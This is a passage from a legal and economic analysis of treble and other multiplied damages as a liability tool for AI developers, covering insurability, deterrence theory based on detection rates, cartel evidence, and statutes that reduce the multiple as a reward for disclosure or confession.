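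Calling the multiplier compensation would help patients whose claims might otherwise fail because of a cap or a death, and it would make awards against public hospitals easier to defend. Courts are more likely to accept that label if the statute doesn't separately award interest or payment for losses that are hard to prove, because the multiplier could then compensate for both. But this argument supports only a modest multiple, since a statute that awarded ten times the loss, or required malice, would look punitive whatever the legislature called it. The label could also hurt plaintiffs. Marshall used the remedial purpose of antitrust damages to exclude losses of the wrong kind, and an AI developer could ask a court to do the same.

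Calling the multiplier punitive would make it easier to justify a high multiple, or one that rises with the developer's culpability. But it may also subject the multiplier to all the rules for punitive damages, including state caps and, in many states, limits on insurance. If the state keeps part of the money, the Excessive Fines Clause may apply as well.

Neither label fits Weil's proposal well. In his clinical trial example, the extra $2 billion represents a danger to people who were never hurt, so it does not compensate the participants who would receive it. Weil calls the money punitive damages, but he would charge it even to a developer that had taken reasonable care, which fits poorly with the idea of punishment. A legislature could give the charge its own name and specify how each state rule applies to it. A federal court would probably still treat nearly all of the $2 billion as noncompensatory,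 so the participants would owe tax on that portion and would rank behind ordinary creditors in collecting it if the developer went bankrupt.

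## Will insurance cover the multiplied part?

When a court trebles a $10 million loss, the defendant's insurer may owe $30 million, $10 million or nothing. The amount depends on the policy's terms and on whether state law allows insurance against multiplied damages. Weil and several other writers want to require AI developers to carry insurance. If that insurance does not cover the multiplier, the developer has to pay the extra damages from its own assets.

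### A dog bite in Wisconsin

In 1974 a German shepherd bit nine-year-old Lynn Cieslewicz, who needed 41 stitches. The dog's owners knew it had bitten another girl, so a Wisconsin statute trebled the family's damages of about $10,066. The owner's homeowner's policy promised to pay "all sums" he became legally obligated to pay as damages because of bodily injury. The insurer argued that these words covered only compensation, and that insurance against treble damages was against public policy anyway.

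In *Cieslewicz Ex Rel. Finerty v. Mutual Service Casualty Insurance* (1978), the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated these as separate questions and ruled against the insurer on both. Justice Heffernan read "all sums" as an ordinary policyholder would. If the insurer had wanted to exclude multiplied damages, it could have said so in the policy.

Wisconsin courts had already classed such damages as punitive, but Heffernan did not think that label decided whether public policy allowed people to insure against them. The statute trebled damages automatically, without proof of outrageous conduct, and rich and poor owners paid the same multiple. He accepted that insurance would weaken the punishment, but gave more weight to holding the insurer to a contract it had collected premiums for. He left open whether people could insure against ordinary punitive damages.

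The trebled damages came to about $30,200, but the policy's limit was $25,000, so the owners still owed the difference.

### What business policies say

Business policies often mention multiplied damages, some to cover them and others to exclude them. In *Executive Risk Indemnity, Inc. v. Cigna Corp*, Klein and McEwen (2009) describe a policy covering the health insurer CIGNA that defined a loss to include "treble damages and multiple damages." National Law Review's *Judgment Based Partly on Florida Civil Theft Statute Neither Covered Nor Insurable* describes one that covered punitive damages wherever the law allowed, but excluded "the multiple portion of any multiple damage award." Under that wording, if $10 million in damages were trebled to $30 million, the insurer would pay only the original $10 million.

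Courts have disagreed about whether policies that exclude only "punitive or exemplary damages" also exclude multiplied damages. In 2022 the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that these words excluded the treble damages owed by a driver who leaves the scene of an accident, according to Coverage Opinions' *Are Treble Damages Punitive Damages For Purposes Of Insurability Question* (2023). A federal judge in Connecticut had reached the opposite conclusion about the same words in 2007. Halloran Sage's *Statutory Double and Treble Damages* (2007) explains that punitive damages in Connecticut only repay the plaintiff's legal costs, so the judge did not think the term included a statutory multiple.

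Even a clear exclusion may not apply to every sum that a court multiplies. In a case involving Merge Healthcare, a policy excluded the "multiplied portion of multiplied damages." The trial court had used a multiplier to increase the attorney's fee, and the Seventh Circuit made the insurer pay the whole fee because a fee is not damages, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Seventh Circuit, Moral Hazard Does Not Create Moral Clarity*.

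Settlements make the exclusion harder to apply. If a developer settles a $10 million claim for $18 million because it fears trebling, the insurer can say that $8 million is the multiplied part. The developer can reply that it paid no multiplied damages, because no court awarded any. CIGNA had a similar problem after it settled a set of lawsuits for $140 million. A Pennsylvania appeals court ruled that its policy covered the RICO claims, but the policy did not cover the claims for breach of contract, and the settlement did not divide the money between them. Four years later, the court held that CIGNA had to prove how much of the settlement was for the RICO claims and had failed to, according to *Insured Bears the Burden to Allocate Settlement* (2013).

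Some policies exclude a whole area of law. Many private companies buy directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against their managers and often against the company itself. These policies often exclude antitrust claims very broadly. The D&O Diary's *Court Holds Antitrust Exclusion Bars Coverage for Unjust Enrichment* (2024) reports that one such exclusion also barred coverage for a consumer protection claim because it was part of an antitrust lawsuit.

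Insurers are starting to treat AI in a similar way. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has published optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies, available for use from January 2026. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) reviewed bills that would create new lawsuits over AI, some with treble damages, and advised underwriters to consider adding AI-specific terms. A developer whose policy excludes AI would need a separate policy for AI risks to cover even the original $10 million.

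### What state law allows

Even if a policy covers multiplied damages, state law may stop the insurer from paying them. Most of the law on this concerns punitive damages. *Public Policy and Coverage for Exemplary Damages* (Faust, 2008) reports the Texas Supreme Court's count of the 45 states that had addressed the question. Twenty-five generally allowed insurance for punitive damages, and eight, including California, New York and Illinois, broadly prohibited it. Seven allowed it only for vicarious liability, such as an employer's liability for an employee's actions. By 2023, Coverage Opinions counted 38 states that allowed it in some form.

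Fewer courts have ruled on whether insurance can cover statutory multiples. Connecticut's highest court held in *Tedesco v. Maryland Casualty* that nobody may insure against double or treble damages under a state traffic law, because those damages punish a public wrong. A federal judge ruled the other way in 2007 without mentioning *Tedesco*, and the law firm Halloran Sage expected him to change his mind.

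The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt one rule for all cases. Texas courts first check whether the policy covers punitive damages, then weigh the parties' freedom of contract against the purpose of those damages. The Fifth Circuit applied this test after a resident died in a care facility with a record of serious problems. According to *Fifth Circuit Allocates Between Covered and Uncovered Amounts*, the court held that the policy covered punitive damages but that the facts were too extreme to let the insurer pay them.

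The table assumes that a court has trebled a $10 million loss, that the policy limit is at least $30 million, and that the policy covers all damages unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Insurer pays | Developer pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State allows coverage (Wisconsin, probably Delaware) | $30 million | nothing |
| Policy excludes the multiplied portion | $10 million | $20 million |
| State forbids insurance for the multiple (Connecticut under *Tedesco*) | $10 million | $20 million |
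| State allows it only for vicarious liability, and the company itself was at fault | $10 million | $20 million |
| Willful act under California law | nothing | $30 million |
| Policy excludes AI claims | nothing | $30 million |

### California and Delaware

California's rule can prevent insurance from covering a victim's compensation as well as the multiplied part. Section 533 of the state's Insurance Code relieves an insurer of liability for any loss the policyholder caused willfully. Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, points out that the section does not bar coverage for negligence.

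Judge Legge applied section 533 to an antitrust judgment in *Trailer Marine Transport Corp. v. Chicago Insurance* (1992). A jury had found that a shipping company knowingly conspired against a rival, and the court had trebled an award of several million dollars. The company's policy covered a rival's lost profits, whereas most general liability policies cover only physical damage. Legge still held that the insurer owed nothing. He did not think section 533 required proof that the company specifically intended to injure its rival, because the harm was inherent in the conspiracy.

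If a statute trebles damages only for knowing violations, proving one can therefore reduce what plaintiffs collect. Suppose an AI developer in California has $5 million in assets and $50 million in insurance. If injured patients prove a negligent violation, they can collect their $10 million from the insurer. If they also prove that the developer acted willfully, the judgment rises to $30 million, but the insurer can refuse to pay, and they collect at most the developer's $5 million. Something similar apparently happened in the Florida case that National Law Review describes. The plaintiff proved that its opponents had stolen from it, but the court then held that theft was uninsurable, so the insurers owed the plaintiff nothing.

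Delaware is much more permissive. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), its highest court required an insurer to pay for losses from fraud by a company's chief executive. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Courts Issue Important D&O Insurance Decisions* reads the court's analysis as suggesting that public policy places no limit on D&O coverage in Delaware, so insurers have to rely on their exclusions. It adds that punitive damages are also insurable there.

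Delaware's rule applies to many companies based elsewhere, because the law of the state of incorporation will usually govern a D&O policy (Noreuil and Gill 2021, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy*). OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are Delaware corporations with headquarters in California. But claims by patients injured by an AI system would normally fall under a general or professional liability policy, and a court might apply a different state's law to that policy.

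Companies often try to settle the question in advance with a most-favorable-law clause. The insurer agrees to judge whether punitive or multiplied damages are insurable under the law of whichever connected state most favors the policyholder. That might be the state where the company is incorporated or headquartered, or where the harm occurred. A California developer could use such a clause to invoke Delaware law, though a California court might refuse to let a contract override section 533.

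### Does insurance defeat the purpose?

Judge John Minor Wisdom made the best-known argument against coverage in *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962). Punitive damages are supposed to hurt the wrongdoer, and he saw "no point in punishing the insurance company," which has done nothing wrong. The insurer would also recover the cost by raising premiums, so the public would pay for the punishment.

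Heffernan replied that an insurer would probably raise premiums most for owners whose dogs had already attacked someone. The cost would then fall mainly on people who create the same kind of risk, and no single owner would face ruin. His reply depends on the insurer being able to tell dangerous customers from safe ones, which is easy when a dog has already bitten somebody but hard with a new AI model.

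Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Coverage makes a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it with inspections, safety conditions, large deductibles and premiums that reflect the risk. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it causes. Insurers sometimes fail, for example by underpricing risk to win customers or by encouraging companies to fill in checklists.

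Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. A company loses sales when its product injures its own customers, but market pressure is much weaker when the product endangers strangers. He thinks the frontier AI industry fits this description, but doubts that useful insurance will develop there unless lawmakers intervene. He would require coverage only for catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialized insurer owned by the developers. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because a pure captive leaves the risk with the developer and adds no outsider to check its work.

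Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants regularly. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant owners must join to belong to their mutual insurer. The institute once got a utility's two top executives fired by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings the executives had ignored. The precedent is encouraging but not a close match, because an AI insurer would have to manage without the strong public regulator that nuclear plants have. Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the reasons the nuclear industry policed itself well.

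### Requiring insurance that cannot cover the multiplier

Suppose a legislature trebles damages because it believes that ordinary awards reflect only a third of the danger from unsafe AI. It also requires every developer to carry $50 million of insurance, but state law forbids insurance for the multiplied part. A developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and it could eliminate the risk for $200,000 a year. Ignoring the insurer's overhead, the expected costs are:

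| Rule and developer | Insurer expects to pay | Developer expects to pay itself | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier uninsurable, developer has $100 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Multiplier uninsurable, developer has $5 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Multiplier insured | $300,000 | nothing | $300,000 |

The rich developer will pay for the precaution under either rule, if its insurer lowers the premium in return. The poor developer will not pay for the precaution if the multiplier is uninsurable, because it has only $5 million to lose. The ban therefore weakens deterrence for the companies that compulsory insurance was meant to reach. If the insurer covers the multiplier, the poor developer has to pay a premium based on the full $30 million, and the precaution becomes worthwhile if the insurer can verify that the developer took it. Otherwise, the premium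 stays the same and the poor developer has no reason to spend the $200,000.

The conflict is much larger in Weil's clinical trial example, where the participants lose $10 million and the extra award is $2 billion. An insurer that could not cover the extra award would set its premium for a $10 million risk and would have little reason to investigate the danger that most concerns Weil.

### Ways to resolve the conflict

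The simplest solution is for the statute to declare the multiplied part insurable and require every compulsory policy to cover it. The statute would have to override the usual exclusions and the state's public policy, and in California it would also need an express exception to section 533. To preserve the punishment for deliberate wrongdoing, the statute could require the insurer to pay the victims and let it recover the money from the developer. That way, victims would not lose the insurance money by proving that the wrongdoing was deliberate, though the insurer might recover little from a developer with no assets. A legislature could also make every developer pay a fixed share of the multiplied part, such as 20 percent, so that some of the developer's own money stays at risk.

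Alternatively, the legislature could leave the multiplier uninsurable and require developers to set aside money for it in a bond or trust. That keeps the full threat of punishment, but a startup that must lock up $20 million has less to spend on everything else, including safety.

A liability cap could keep total damages within what insurers will cover. Trout argues for limiting developers' liability for catastrophic accidents, partly because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. He would set the limit well above what developers could pay themselves, but thinks a cap far above $200 billion would discourage AI development without making it much safer. He later estimated that private coverage is only about $20 billion per company, so insurers could not cover liability anywhere near $200 billion.

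If a statute capped the whole award at $50 million, the victims of a $60 million accident would lose $10 million of their compensation. Capping only the multiplied part would avoid this. With $50 million of required coverage, a $10 million loss would still lead to a trebled award of $30 million. A $25 million loss would lead to an award of $50 million instead of $75 million, and a $60 million loss to an award of $60 million, with no multiplier. The drawback is that the multiplier shrinks as accidents become more serious and disappears for the worst ones.

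The government could cover losses beyond the private limit. It already shares insurers' losses from terrorism and has a program to indemnify nuclear operators, and Trout envisions similar arrangements for uninsurable AI risks. Such a backstop should pay only compensation. If it also paid the multiplied part, taxpayers would be paying for the developer's punishment, and Wisdom's objection would apply more strongly than it does to private insurance. The government could keep some of the deterrent by charging each developer an annual fee based on its risk, but it would have the same trouble as a private insurer judging how dangerous a new model is.

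## Is three the right number to deter wrongdoing?

Congress left no calculation to support the number three, but economists have worked out when it would be correct. If a company has to pay for only one in three of the harms it causes, trebling the damages makes its average payment equal to the average harm. The best evidence on whether companies face those odds comes from price-fixing cartels.

### Harm divided by the chance of paying

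Suppose a company can save $5 million by taking a shortcut that will cost other people $10 million. The victims may never discover who hurt them, so the company has only a one-in-three chance of having to pay. With single damages it expects to pay $3.3 million, so the shortcut looks profitable. Treble damages raise the expected payment to $10 million, which equals the harm and exceeds the company's savings.

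If H is the harm, p is the chance that the company has to pay, and m is the multiple, the company expects to pay p × m × H. That equals H when m is 1/p. So if the chance of paying is one in two, damages should be double the harm, and if it is one in ten, they should be ten times the harm.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the idea to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and credits its place in modern economics to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment. Landes (1983), in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, applied Becker's reasoning to antitrust. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100. Customers lose another $50 in benefits because the higher price leads them to buy less, and enforcing the law costs $10. The total harm is $160, so if the chance of conviction is one in three, the right penalty is $480, three times the harm.

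An American court would award only $300 plus an attorney's fee, because it trebles the overcharge and ignores the purchases customers gave up. With these numbers, treble damages are too low even when p is one third.

Landes assumes that companies care only about the average outcome, so a one-in-three chance of losing $480 matters as much to them as a certain loss of $160. The rule also works only if the defendant can pay the multiplied sum and its chance of having to pay doesn't depend on how it behaves. Craswell adds that deterrence depends on the chance the company believes it faces.

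Landes wanted to deter only conduct that does more harm than good, so he did not want the penalty to be as high as possible. If the cartel in his example also cut production costs by $51, society would gain slightly from it (leaving enforcement costs aside), and a penalty above $151 would prevent that gain. Real cartels rarely do more good than harm. But most AI releases are useful, so a penalty far above the harm could do real damage by deterring them.

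*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses the same reasoning to argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. It treats punishment as a separate goal. Calandrillo (2010) concludes that deterrence gives no reason to require intentional or shocking conduct for punitive damages, and that very large awards based on moral outrage can deter too much. On this view, which is nearly the opposite of patent law, a company that openly copies a patented machine should owe single damages, while an honest company whose mistakes usually go unnoticed should owe a multiple.

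### How many cartels get caught?

In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that a price-fixing conspiracy has at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of federal indictment in a given year. They measured how long conspiracies lasted in a large sample of Justice Department cases, then fitted a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end.

If 13 to 17 percent were p, the right multiple would be about six to eight. But most cartels last for several years, and prosecutors get a new chance to catch them each year. If the annual chance stays constant, the chance of ever getting caught rises quickly:

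| Years the cartel lasts | Chance of getting caught | Multiple under the 1/p rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13–17% | 5.9–7.7 |
| 3 | 34–43% | 2.3–2.9 |
| 7 | 62–73% | 1.4–1.6 |
| 10 | 75–84% | 1.2–1.3 |

The multiples for the longer cartels are somewhat too low, because a cartel that runs its full course does more harm than one that prosecutors stop early. Even so, the same estimate that seems to imply a multiple of six to eight implies less than treble damages for a cartel that lasts seven years.

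The two rates are easy to confuse. Lande's *Are Antitrust "Treble" Damages Really Single Damages?* (1993) cites Bryant and Eckard's figure as the share of conspiracies that the government successfully prosecutes, without mentioning that the figure is annual.

The lifetime figures in the table are probably too optimistic. Bryant and Eckard could measure only cartels that the government had found, and the ones it never finds may be better hidden. Their figure is also an upper limit, and it measures indictments, not payments. If investigators find 60 percent of cartels, buyers sue 70 percent of those, and the buyers win 80 percent of their suits, only 34 percent of cartels pay, which is close to the one in three that treble damages fit. Private plaintiffs sometimes find cartels that prosecutors have missed, which raises p.

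Other estimates are much lower. Lande quotes Douglas Ginsburg, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who told the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1986 that price fixers had less than a one-in-ten chance of detection, indictment and conviction. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI 2014) said in a public comment that it thought authorities probably catch and convict cartels no more than 25 percent of the time. These figures imply multiples of more than ten and at least four, respectively.

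The estimates are consistent with almost any multiple from one and a half to ten. Three is a reasonable compromise, but nobody could have derived it from this evidence.

### Are treble damages really treble?

Lande, a law professor, argues that a trebled award is often no larger than the harm. His calculation starts with $1 of overcharge and adds costs that courts leave out of the base:

| Running total | Low estimate | High estimate |
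| --- | --- | --- |
| Overcharge | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| With lost interest | $1.68 | $2.18 |
| With purchases that buyers gave up | $2.10 | $3.27 |
| With purchases given up because other sellers raised prices too | $2.16 | $3.99 |
| With the costs of the lawsuit | $2.76 | $5.64 |
| Award, including attorney's fee | about $3.00 | about $2.70 |
| Award divided by harm | 1.09 | 0.48 |

Lost interest makes a large difference because antitrust cases are slow. Lande estimated from several earlier studies that a typical cartel lasts seven or eight years and that a judgment comes about four and a half years after the suit begins. The fourth row reflects umbrella effects, which occur when a cartel's higher price lets competitors outside the cartel charge more as well. OPEC never sold as much as 70 percent of the non-communist world's oil, but it raised the price of oil everywhere, and even the price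 of coal.

The time limit reduces the award further. A buyer who discovers an eight-year conspiracy in its last year may recover for only the final four years. Plaintiffs can sometimes recover for earlier years if the defendants actively concealed the conspiracy, but Lande still estimates that the limit eliminates 13 to 26 percent of damages.

One average estimate is that awards equal 68 percent of the harm. If one cartel in three pays, awards would have to be more than four times as large for the average payment to equal the average harm.

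Lande calls his figures rough, and the interest rates he used now look high. They were averages from 1972 to 1991, 7.69 percent for Treasury bills and 10.22 percent for the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers. With interest at 3 percent and his other figures unchanged, awards would range from about 0.7 to 1.4 times the harm. "Treble" damages would therefore still be far below three times the harm, although the conclusion that they fall short of single damages depends partly on high interest rates.

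Sidak looks at the same problem from the defendant's side in *Antitrust Treble Damages and Economic Efficiency*, which he wrote in 1977 and published 49 years later. A cartel can earn interest on the overcharge during the lawsuit, then pay damages in dollars that inflation has made less valuable. Sidak also counts the tax deduction for damages as a reduction in their cost. Lande disagrees about the deduction because the cartel paid tax on the overcharge. At a 21 percent tax rate, a company keeps 79 cents of each dollar it overcharges and pays $2.37 after deducting $3 in damages, which is still three times as much. Lande seems right, at least when the tax rate stays the same and the company can deduct the whole award.

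### What cartels pay when they settle

Most private cases settle, so the trebled award is usually only a threat. Connor and Lande (2015), in *Not Treble Damages*, looked for every completed private American cartel case discovered between 1990 and mid-2014, and found enough information on 71. They compared the money plaintiffs recovered with neutral scholarly estimates of the overcharge.

The median recovery was 37 percent of single damages. The victims of 57 cartels (80 percent) recovered less than their original loss, and in 12 of those cases less than a tenth of it. Victims received more than double damages in only seven cases. At the median rate, the furniture company in the adhesive example would receive $740,000 for its $2 million overcharge, instead of $6 million.

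Some of this gap is expected, because a plaintiff who settles avoids the risk of losing. If that were the only reason, a settlement of 37 percent would imply that the plaintiff had about a 12 percent chance of winning treble damages. That seems low for a typical cartel case, so plaintiffs probably also accepted less to avoid delay and expense, or because the defendants couldn't pay more. Some overcharge estimates could also be too high.

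If prosecutors catch a quarter of cartels, and those cartels pay 37 percent of the overcharge, the average private payment is about 9 cents per dollar overcharged. This rough figure omits criminal fines and prison sentences, which may deter executives more than damages do, and it averages over wide differences among cartels. *The Incoherence of Punishment in Antitrust Law* (2003) argues that the real problem is that nobody can predict how severe the punishment will be in a given case.

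### Lawful conduct and open violations

The evidence of weak deterrence comes mainly from secret cartels, but trebling applies to all antitrust violations, including some that are hard to distinguish from useful business. Suppose two companies are considering a lawful, harmless joint venture that would earn them $20 million, and they think there is a 10 percent chance that a court will wrongly condemn it and find damages of $100 million. With single damages, they expect to lose $10 million in court, so they go ahead. Trebling raises the expected loss to $30 million, so they abandon the venture.

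Competitors' lawsuits increase this danger. A company might cut its prices below cost, hoping to drive out a rival and then raise them again. If the rival survives, Landes argues, the public has gained from the low prices and the company has lost money on its failed plan, so the right penalty is zero. But the rival may still sue for three times its lost profits. Landes would let competitors sue only when they can enforce the law more cheaply than customers with small claims, and he would base the award on the public's loss instead of the competitor's lost profits. *Brunswick* stops some of these suits by excluding losses that come from competition itself.

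Some violations are also impossible to hide. A merger of two large companies is public, so the chance of detection is close to one. Landes thinks the most important criticism of treble damages is that they apply to such violations. According to Lande, many antitrust specialists would keep treble damages for secret price fixing and allow single damages for the rest. The chance of detection is so different for secret and open violations that it is hard to use it to defend a fixed multiple of three for both, though lost interest and other uncounted costs would still justify some increase over single damages.

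A higher multiple can make a defendant less likely to pay. Lande describes an argument that judges reluctant to impose treble damages have interpreted antitrust law more narrowly and examined claims more strictly. If trebling reduced a plaintiff's chance of winning from 60 to 20 percent, the defendant's expected payment would be the same as under single damages.

### Craswell's objection to a fixed multiple

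Craswell questions the assumption that a company's chance of paying damages stays the same however it behaves. Suppose a factory has a 1 percent chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million in damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, saving society $10,000 on average (1 percent of $1 million). The factory should take the precaution if it costs less than that.

If the factory has a 25 percent chance of paying either way, single damages give it only a $2,500 reason to take the precaution. Multiplying damages by four corrects this. But careful companies are often less likely to face a lawsuit or lose one. Suppose the precaution also reduces the chance of paying from 25 to 10 percent:

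| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single damages | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Treble damages | $45,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Multiple of 4 for the careless factory and 10 for the careful one | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Single damages now give the factory exactly the right incentive, even though it will usually escape liability. Treble damages would lead it to spend up to $30,000 on a precaution worth $10,000. The 1/p rule also works, but only if the court calculates a separate multiple for each defendant. The court would then have to make a careful factory pay $50 million after a leak and a careless one $24 million, which few judges or voters would accept as fair.

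The best fixed multiple depends on how much taking care reduces the chance of paying. Craswell calculates that if the precaution reduces that chance only from 25 to 20 percent, the best multiple is two. If the chance falls to 5 percent, the best multiple is 0.8, which is less than full compensation. In his model, the best fixed multiple is never higher than the multiple under the 1/p rule and is usually lower.

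This is a serious objection to setting a multiple directly from a detection rate, but it concerns only how carefully the factory operates. Under single damages, the careful factory expects to pay $5,000 for $50,000 of expected harm, so its product is too cheap and people will buy too much of it. In this example, no fixed multiple can correct both the factory's level of care and its output.

Courts make mistakes, so even careful companies will worry about a very high multiple and may become too cautious. If courts could apply the multiple only to reckless companies, without error, careful companies could ignore it, and the exact number would hardly matter as long as it was high enough.

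### What is the chance of paying for AI harm?

There is no established detection rate for AI harms, and a single rate would mean little, because some incidents are obvious and others are almost impossible to trace. A victim has to notice the harm, connect it to a particular model and then win in court. The chances below are invented to show how much p could vary:

| Incident | Victim notices | Someone traces it to the model | Victim wins | p | 1/p |
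| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital system recommends a dangerous dose and records it | 95% | 95% | 80% | 72% | 1.4 |
| Swindler uses a chatbot on the developer's servers | 90% | 40% | 70% | 25% | 4 |
| Criminal writes malware with a model he has downloaded | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 44 |

If the only aim were to correct for undetected harm, a multiple of three would be too high for the hospital case and much too low for the malware. The malware case shows the limits of any multiplier, because courts might strike down an award of 44 times the loss as unconstitutional, and so few victims would collect it that developers might ignore the threat. A detection rate cannot determine the size of Weil's proposed award, because he wants it to cover catastrophes that nobody could pay for.

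Developers can also influence these odds, for example by keeping a model on their own servers and logging its use. If that raised the chance of tracing the malware attack from 5 to 40 percent, p would rise from about 2 to 18 percent. Under a treble damages statute, the developer's expected payment for an attack that costs $10 million would then rise from $675,000 to $5.4 million. Unlike Craswell's factory, which lowered its chance of paying by being more careful, this developer would lower it by leaving less evidence. Developers have other reasons to publish their models or to keep logs, but the statute would give them a financial reason to publish, since published models are harder to trace.

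A legislature could set a higher multiple for developers that hide an incident or destroy their logs, since those acts make victims less likely to collect. It could also require developers to keep logs and report incidents, with a civil penalty for failing to do so. In the malware example, good logs would let many more victims prove who was responsible and would reduce the multiple needed from 44 to between five and six.

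## Can a lower multiple reward good conduct?

A law can encourage openness by charging a higher multiple to companies that hide an incident. Congress has usually instead kept a high multiple as the rule and let defendants pay less if they meet a stated condition, which lawyers call detrebling. Some of these laws lower the multiple for companies that show the government their plans in advance, and others lower it for companies that confess afterwards.

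### What earns a discount

| Law | What the defendant must do | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export Trading Company Act (1982) | obtain a government certificate for a described export plan | single damages, and a presumption that the certified conduct was lawful |
| National Cooperative Research Act (1984), extended to joint production in 1993 | notify the government of the venture within 90 days | single damages |
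| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | notify the government of standards work within 90 days | single damages, for the organization only |
| Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, or ACPERA (2004) | confess first to prosecutors, then help the victims | single damages on its own sales, and no joint liability |
| False Claims Act (since 1986) | report within 30 days of learning of the violation, and cooperate | possibly as little as double damages |
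| SAFETY Act (2002) | win approval for an anti-terrorism product and carry insurance | no punitive damages, and a cap on liability |

The export law requires the most from a company before it acts. Suppose a group of almond growers wants to set a joint price for foreign buyers. To get a certificate, the growers must convince the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General that their plan won't substantially reduce competition or unreasonably affect prices in the United States. Prosecutors then cannot charge them for anything they do within the certificate's terms. Anyone who sues them and loses must pay their legal fees.

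The research law requires only a notice, which the government publishes but does not have to approve. Judges must weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, even if the companies never file a notice. A successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, an attorney's fee and, normally, interest from the date of the injury. On a $10 million loss suffered eight years before judgment, simple interest at 5 percent brings the award to $14 million, compared with $30 million under the usual treble-damages rule. Congress removed the multiplier but restored some of the compensation it normally replaces.

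The 2004 standards law protects an organization that writes technical standards, but not the companies whose employees sit on its committees. The Hydrolevel case shows why Congress distinguished between them. Hydrolevel made a boiler safety device. An executive of its main competitor was also an officer of the engineering society's boiler committee, and he helped arrange a letter from the society suggesting that the device was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. Under the 2004 law, a society that had filed a notice might owe only single damages for such a letter, but the competitor would still owe treble.

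To qualify for the False Claims Act discount, a company must report before the government starts a case and before the company knows of any investigation. Even then, the judge does not have to grant the discount, which reduces the damages but not the penalty for each claim.

The SAFETY Act applies to lawsuits over terrorist attacks in which an approved product, such as a bomb scanner, failed to prevent harm. It bars damages that do not compensate for an actual loss, which would probably include the extra part of a multiplied award. It also caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the Department of Homeland Security requires it to carry. If the scanner's maker must carry $50 million in insurance, victims who together lose $80 million can collect at most $50 million from it. The department can also certify a product after reviewing whether it is safe and works as intended, which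 gives the seller a defense that usually defeats the claim.

### The cartel member that confesses

Since 1993, the Justice Department has offered not to prosecute the first member of a cartel that confesses and cooperates. But customers were likely to sue once they learned of the cartel, and the company that confessed could then owe treble damages on the whole cartel's sales. Congress passed the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) to remove this deterrent. A company that qualifies owes only the actual damages on its own sales, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

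Suppose two companies overcharge their customers by $100 million. One made 40 percent of the sales and confesses, and the other made 60 percent. The example leaves out attorney's fees.

| Situation | Applicant owes | Co-conspirator owes | Customers can collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ACPERA | up to $300 million | up to $300 million | $300 million |
| Applicant qualifies | $40 million | $260 million | $300 million |
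| Applicant qualifies, and the co-conspirator has only $50 million | $40 million | $260 million, but can pay $50 million | $90 million |

The co-conspirator remains liable for the whole trebled loss, so it covers the applicant's discount as long as it has the money. If it does not, the customers recover less. In the last row they collect less than they lost, although without ACPERA a solvent applicant could have paid them the full $300 million.

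The discount gives a company less reason to confess than it appears to. If the company expects to pay treble damages on its own sales when caught, the expected cost of silence is $120 million times the chance of having to pay. Confessing costs $40 million for sure, so it is cheaper only if that chance is greater than one in three. Several of the estimates in the previous section were lower. Many cartels also settle for less than single damages, which makes silence cheaper still, so much of the incentive to confess in a cartel case has to come from fear of prison. Under the False Claims Act, where the discount is only from treble to double damages, the chance would have to exceed two in three (ignoring penalties).

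### What ACPERA changed

*Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 78 leniency applications in the six years before ACPERA and 81 in the six years after. The result depends on the period, and comparing five years on each side shows a 22 percent increase. Applications had also jumped to 25 in 2003, the year before Congress passed the law.

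The mix of applications changed more, with successful applications that revealed a cartel unknown to the Justice Department rising from 17 to 33. A confession program should produce that result, but ACPERA's discount on civil damages was not the only change that could have caused it. ACPERA also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million, and other countries were adopting leniency programs at the same time. GAO interviewed lawyers for 18 successful applicants, and all of them ranked prison or corporate fines above civil damages as a reason to confess. Only four of those applicants had come forward after ACPERA, so the interviews provide little evidence about how the discount worked.

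The discount also attracted companies that had little to confess. Of the 25 applications submitted in fiscal year 2005, 19 were withdrawn or rejected, and 17 of those involved no criminal violation. Officials thought companies had rushed to report borderline conduct in case it qualified. The problem faded as lawyers learned the rules and the department let companies reserve their place in line while they investigated.

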